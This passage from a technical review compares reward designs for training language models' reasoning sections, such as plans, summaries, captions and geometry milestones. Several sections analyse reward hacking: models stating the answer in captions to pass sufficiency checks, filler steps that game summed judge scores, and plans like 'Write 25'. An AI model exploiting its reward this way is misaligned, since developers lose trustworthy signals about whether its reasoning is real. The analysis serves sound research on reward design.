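| With repair and plan protection (PACT) | 69.0% | 89.7% |

The second row shows that correcting actions can make them match the plan less often, probably because training sometimes paired a wrong plan with the right action, which taught the model to disregard the plan. The full method completed 80 tasks, ten more than ordinary GRPO. On 369 desktop tasks, a version of PACT completed 163, compared with 151.

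Cai and colleagues also took 23 cases in which the ordinary GRPO model had written a correct plan but acted wrongly, gave each model that same reasoning, and let it choose a new action. PACT chose correctly in all 23. The ordinary model chose correctly in 13, so some of its original failures did not recur.

This test holds the reasoning fixed and changes the model, so it is not a substitution test. A model that ignored the plan and found the right button from the screen would also score 23 out of 23. Giving the model a plan to press a different button would show whether it follows the plan or relies on the screen.

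In another 30 cases, the models wrote their own plans. With PACT, 23 of the plans were correct, compared with 19 for the version with repair but no protection. In 24 cases, both models' actions matched their plans, but PACT's plan was wrong in six of these and the other model's in eleven. A perfect agreement score therefore included actions that carried out the wrong plan.

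## Rewarding what a section contributes

To favour good plans over bad ones, a reward has to depend on what the plan contains, not just on whether the actions match it. Developers can design the system so that its next step depends on the section, test whether the section alone leads to the right answer, check intermediate results against known ones, or have another model judge the section or act on it.

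### Summaries that the next round needs

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in rounds. In each round, the model reasons for a while and then writes a summary. The system extracts the summary, discards the reasoning, and starts the next round with only the original question and that summary. The run ends when the model writes a conclusion instead of a summary or, in training, after five rounds. The main purpose is to reduce computation, which rises steeply with the length of the generated text.

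A run's reward is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives every round in the run the same advantage, so a good summary in the first round can get credit for a correct answer three rounds later.

Yan and colleagues decided against a format reward. If a summary is malformed, the program cannot find it, so the next round never starts and the run ends without an answer. The outcome reward therefore already discourages bad formatting, and they worry that a separate format reward would encourage superficial template matching. They did not test this by training with a format reward. Their choice also assumes that the model can already produce the format, because it learns little from the outcome reward if most runs end early. Their models first learned the format from worked examples with summaries written by another language model.

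Reinforcement learning then raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 50.9%. A version that reasoned in one long block went from 26.7% to 38.8%.

To examine the summaries themselves, the team ran a substitution test, replacing the model's summaries with ones from an outside model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Source of the summaries | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
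| Before reinforcement learning, own | 29.5% | 27.9% | 71.6% |
| Before reinforcement learning, outside | 32.4% | 28.8% | 73.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, own | 50.9% | 35.8% | 85.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, outside | 48.4% | 33.6% | 84.6% |

The outside summaries helped at first and hurt later. Yan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model the format, while reinforcement learning taught it to write summaries it could use. The differences are small given that the benchmarks have only a few dozen problems each, but they go in the same direction on all three. The test replaces one sensible summary with another, so it gives little idea of how heavily the model relies on its summaries. Substituting a summary of an unrelated problem would be a harsher test.

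This design leaves the model several ways around the summary. The original question stays in the prompt, so the model can ignore a poor summary and start again. It can also finish in one round and write no summary at all. That matters when the developer rewards speed, as the team did in some runs by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{5}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds. A correct answer then earns 1 point after one round, 0.96 after two and 0.36 after five. When the team tried a steeper penalty, under which a second round cost 0.2 points instead of 0.04, the model cut its rounds too quickly and its accuracy collapsed near the end of training.

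Nothing checks whether a summary is true, either. If the first summary contains a mistake and the second round corrects it, the shared advantage reinforces both the mistake and the correction. A summary also only needs to be useful to the model that wrote it. When the team gave the trained model's summaries to the original DeepSeek model, it continued from them less successfully than the trained model did, although it was also weaker at math.

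### Closing the route from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tackles the first of these gaps by blocking routes from the prompt to the answer that bypass the reasoning. A standard result in information theory explains why this should help. Let $X$ be the problem, $Z$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. If everything the answer draws from the problem has to pass through the reasoning, then

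$$I(X;A) \le I(X;Z)$$

When a model answers from its reasoning alone, the answer cannot carry more information about the problem than the reasoning does. Suppose a model faces 64 equally likely problems with 64 different answers and gets them all right. Then $I(X;A)$ is $\log 64$, or about 4.2 nats, and $I(X;Z)$ must also be $\log 64$. If the reasoning were "Adding the given numbers leads to the result" for every problem, $I(X;Z)$ would be zero, and the model could only guess how many rolls the baker has left.

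The inequality does not apply to *InftyThink+*, where each round can draw on the question directly. It also does not guarantee reasoning in any ordinary sense, because a block containing only "25" satisfies it. If the question is no longer in the model's context, the model cannot recover a number from the question that it did not write down.

### Can the section support the answer alone?

A sufficiency check closes the bypass only while scoring. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, used one to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model. With an ordinary template of reasoning and answer, GRPO had led to short, uninformative reasoning. They therefore added a caption section in which the model describes the image before it reasons, and they scored the caption as follows:

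1. The model sees the image and the question, then writes a caption, its reasoning and an answer.
2. A program gives the caption and the question, without the image, to the language part of the same model.
3. The caption earns 1 point if the resulting answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{caption}}$$

The table shows the effect of the caption section separately from the effect of its reward. The team trained on one dataset for the first two benchmarks and on another for the last two.

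| Benchmark | No training | GRPO | GRPO with a caption section | GRPO with a caption section and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5% | 59.0% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| MathVision | 19.1% | 18.2% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| MMStar | 52.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| MMBench | 82.1% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

Adding the caption section raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 points over plain GRPO, and rewarding the caption's content raised it by another 2.1. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the new template and its instructions. A template can help by giving the model a labelled place for work it would otherwise skip, even if that work isn't graded.

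The gains may not carry over to other tests. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) evaluated the released Visionary-R1 model on seven benchmarks. It averaged 33.9%, compared with 35.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Other results on format have shown that prompts and grading can affect such comparisons a lot.

**A section can pass a sufficiency check by stating the answer.** Suppose the baker's problem comes as a photograph of 7 trays of 12 rolls next to a sign marked "59 sold", and the question is how many rolls are left.

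| Description of the photograph | Can a reader without the photograph answer? |
|---|---|
| A bakery counter with trays of fresh rolls. | No |
| There are 7 trays of 12 rolls, and a sign says that 59 have sold. | Yes, if its arithmetic is right |
| There are 25 rolls left. | Yes |

The developer wants the second description, but the third is safer because the reader only has to repeat a number. If the reader does the arithmetic correctly 90% of the time, the second earns 0.9 points on average and the third earns 1. The reward therefore favors putting the answer in the description whenever the model can work it out silently.

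Something similar happened in one run of Visionary-R1, where Xia and colleagues used a small, constant KL penalty. The model wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the think block empty. It scored 60.7% on MathVista, slightly worse than before training. With a penalty five times larger, the outputs became long and meaningless partway through training. A penalty that began at the larger value and gradually fell avoided both problems.

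The team also tried to filter out such captions by prompting the reader to return "Hacking Sample" instead of an answer if the text contains solutions, explanations or words such as "because" and "therefore". This would catch "There are 25 rolls left" if the reader, a 3-billion-parameter model, can recognise it as a solution. For other questions, a description can't be clearly separated from a solution. If the question is how many rolls have sold, an accurate description of the sign already contains the answer.

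### Separate rewards for seeing and answering

Li and colleagues used a similar check to train the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL and a third model. In the first pass, the model sees the image and writes a description, reasoning and an answer. In the second, the same model gets only the question and its own description, and it earns a reward if it reaches the right answer again. The team computed a separate advantage for each pass to keep the two rewards distinct. The second-pass prompt does not filter out descriptions that state the answer.

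Removing the sufficiency reward and the separate advantages lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 48.8% to 47.6% for the smaller Qwen model and from 52.2% to 50.3% for the larger one. Both were removed together, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. For the larger model, one benchmark on estimating numbers accounts for more than half of the drop. Accuracy on the other six fell by an average of 0.8 points.

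The paper's formulas apply the sufficiency reward to the text from the second pass, not to the description from the first. This would mostly train the model to answer from a description, not to write a better one, which makes it even harder to credit the reward with improving descriptions. Results on text-only mathematics fit this reading. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8% on MATH-500, compared with 68.2% for a version trained on the same data with rewards for answers and format only.

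Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a right answer after a description from which Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer. They call this the language shortcut rate, on the theory that the model must have relied on general knowledge instead of the image. With the sufficiency reward, the simple average over the seven benchmarks was 8.4% for the smaller model, compared with 9.1% without it. For the larger model it was 8.7% either way. (The paper gives higher averages, including 9.8% and 10.1% for the larger model, which do not match the simple means of its own scores.)

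The name of this measure is also misleading. In the first pass, the model can still see the image while it reasons and answers. If it leaves the sign out of its description but looks at the sign when it answers, this counts as a shortcut even though the model used the image. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can write a perfect description and then answer without using it. Showing that a section is sufficient to support the answer therefore doesn't show that the model used it.

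The extra computation is moderate. Twenty training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO. The check needs no labels beyond the final answers.

The same idea works without images. *Structure-R1* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to turn retrieved documents into tables, timelines or other structured notes. A second pass then answers the question from the notes alone, to check that they are sufficient. An output with no notes in the required tags gets zero for this part of its reward. The sufficiency check therefore also acts as a format reward for the notes section, much as a failed summary ends a run in *InftyThink+*.

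### Rewarding correct partial answers

A program can check a step directly if it has the right answer to that step. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to alternate between thinking and giving partial answers. For a question that combines two facts, the model might find the first, state it, think again and then state the second. The training data consisted of logic puzzles and multi-step factual questions with known intermediate answers.

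Since the format reward levelled off long before accuracy did, the team concentrated on the partial answers. A rollout earns extra points for correct ones only if three conditions hold:

- its final answer is right
- its format is valid
- accuracy on the current batch of problems has not dropped noticeably below the previous batch's

The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five test sets after training with PPO.

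| Format and reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One block of thinking, then an answer | 42.0% |
| Partial answers, no reward for them | 41.6% |
| Partial answers, always rewarded | 39.2% |
| Partial answers, conditional reward for each correct one | 47.8% |
| Partial answers, conditional reward only if all are correct | 48.9% |
| Partial answers, conditional reward that favours early ones | 50.1% |

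The new format alone made no real difference to accuracy, although users saw a first partial answer much sooner. Rewarding correct partial answers without conditions was slightly harmful. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model then prioritized local correctness over the final answer. With the best conditional reward, accuracy rose by about 8 points, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained less, rising from 70.4% to 74.3%.

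These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the team reported the version of each model that did best on the test. The smaller model's score on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose surprisingly far, from 30.8% to 48.9%, after training only on puzzles and factual questions.

With the same kind of reward, the model averaged 44.9% on four of the test sets when it stated partial answers while thinking, but 33.1% in a variant where it stated them only after it had finished. Partial answers stated after the thinking cannot guide it, so the gap is indirect evidence that the model used the ones it stated along the way.

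The reward still leaves the thinking between partial answers ungraded. It also cannot help when every final answer in a group is wrong, because then no rollout qualifies for the extra points.

### Geometry milestones

In *Milestones over Outcome*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) give credit for intermediate results whether or not the final answer is right. They use a program that generates geometry problems together with formally verified proofs, and they convert each step of a proof into a question with a numerical answer. For example, a step stating that two line segments are equal becomes a question about the ratio of their lengths, with the answer 1. The last question is the original problem.

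This lets them count how often a correct final answer follows entirely correct milestones. The last column in the table, calculated from the other two, is the share of correct final answers that came with at least one wrong milestone.

| Model | Final answer right | All milestones right | Right answers with a wrong milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 44.5% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 84.0% | 37.1% | 56% |
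| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 4.7% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.4% | 2.3% | 95% |

Getting every milestone right is a strict standard, especially for long proofs. A model that gets a milestone wrong may have guessed the final answer or reached it by another route. Either way, the answer probably did not depend on that milestone. An outcome reward would treat all these outputs as successes.

The training reward is the fraction of milestones the model gets right. Suppose four rollouts all miss the final answer but get 80%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the milestones right. An outcome reward would give them equal scores, so the model would learn nothing from them. With the milestone reward, their GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

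Chen and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 256 problems. They report average accuracy gains of 9.7% on geometry, 8.0% on general mathematics and 2.8% on other reasoning tasks. These gains are measured against the models before this training, so they include whatever an ordinary outcome reward would have achieved. A language model also scored the reasoning, and the larger model's average score rose from 15.7 to 23.7 on the team's own test set and from 66.8 to 69.0 on MATH-500.

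The reward has two weak points. It gives the final answer no more weight than any other milestone, so a rollout with nine of ten milestones correct but a wrong final answer earns 0.9, while one with the right final answer but half the milestones earns 0.5. Some milestones may also be easy to guess. If every pair of equal segments becomes a ratio of 1, a model could learn to answer 1 to every ratio question.

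It is unclear why unconditional credit hurt in the experiment by Xie and colleagues but accompanied gains here. Geometry milestones come from a proof that leads to the answer, so it may be harder for a model to score better on them without also getting better at solving the problem. The two teams also used different training methods and kinds of models, and only one compared conditional with unconditional credit on the same task.

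### Having another model judge or act

Few tasks come with a known answer for every step, so developers often ask a language model to grade the text. Earlier experiments on content moderation and on diagnosing stray agents used such judges. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for vision-language models, scores reasoning for factual grounding, coherence and consistency with the answer, and multiplies its rewards instead of adding them.

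Multiplying the reasoning score by the answer reward means that a right answer with bad reasoning earns nothing, as when correct format is a condition for credit. But a single mistake by the judge can then erase the credit for a correct solution. Adding the scores can also work better in practice, as Kancheti and colleagues found with their consistency score.

Judges that score each step also create a risk of reward hacking. *Stop Summation* (2025), which presents a training method called PURE, traces one kind to adding up the scores of successive steps. The model learned to write thinking steps that scored well without solving the problem. If "Let me consider the quantities carefully" scores 0.9, for example, six such remarks earn 5.4 points, while a two-step solution to the baker's problem with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 1.7.

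PURE uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so extra remarks no longer raise the total. In the baker's example, however, the empty remarks would still score higher, 0.9 to 0.8. Training therefore also needs a reward for solving the problem, and PURE worked best when some training problems carried a reward for correct final answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* identifies a related weakness, in which steps are true but uninformative. "The baker sells rolls" is true, so a judge that looks only for errors would not penalize it.

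A developer can have a model, the executor, carry out a plan and reward the planner if the attempt succeeds, rather than asking the model to judge the plan. Vague plans then get little reward unless the executor can succeed without them. The executor therefore has to be capable enough to follow a good plan but not so capable that it succeeds with a bad one. If it nearly always succeeds by itself, almost every plan gets the same reward, so GRPO has little signal to train on. If it is too weak, every plan fails and the rewards are again identical. Subtracting the executor's success rate without a plan would not help, because that rate is the same for every rollout on a given problem and cancels out of the advantage.

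A planner can also defeat this test by putting the answer in the plan. "Write 25" is easy to carry out and always succeeds on the baker's problem, just as "There are 25 rolls left" passes a sufficiency check. Withholding the problem's details from the planner would prevent this, but the planner usually couldn't plan well without them. The risk is smaller for agents, because no single sentence can replace the actions that heat an apple and put it on a table.

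### Comparing the methods

The table shows whether each method preserves structure in each of the four senses. "Partly" means the method makes a property more likely but is easy to circumvent.

| Method | Format compliance | Input dependence | Correct parts | Downstream use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next round needs the summary | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Worked examples to teach the format |
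| Blocked bypass routes | No | Yes | No | Yes | The model cannot recheck the question |
| Sufficiency check | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | A second pass for every rollout |
| Checked intermediate results | Partly | Yes | Results only | No | A known answer for every step |
| Judge | No | If the judge looks for it | As far as the judge can tell | No | Judge calls for every rollout |
| Executor | Partly | Partly | Partly | By the executor | An attempt at the task for every plan |

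The methods with no downstream use score a section separately from the answer that follows it, so the model can earn the section's reward without using the section to reach its answer. The first two methods affect downstream use because they change what the model can see when it answers, but neither checks whether the section's text is true.

A developer could combine methods from the two groups. For example, *InftyThink+* could check the results in its summaries as well as depend on them if the training problems came with known intermediate answers. The geometry program produces such answers automatically with each proof. For a task like diagnosing depression from a written statement, experts would have to supply them, and they might disagree about which intermediate judgement was right.
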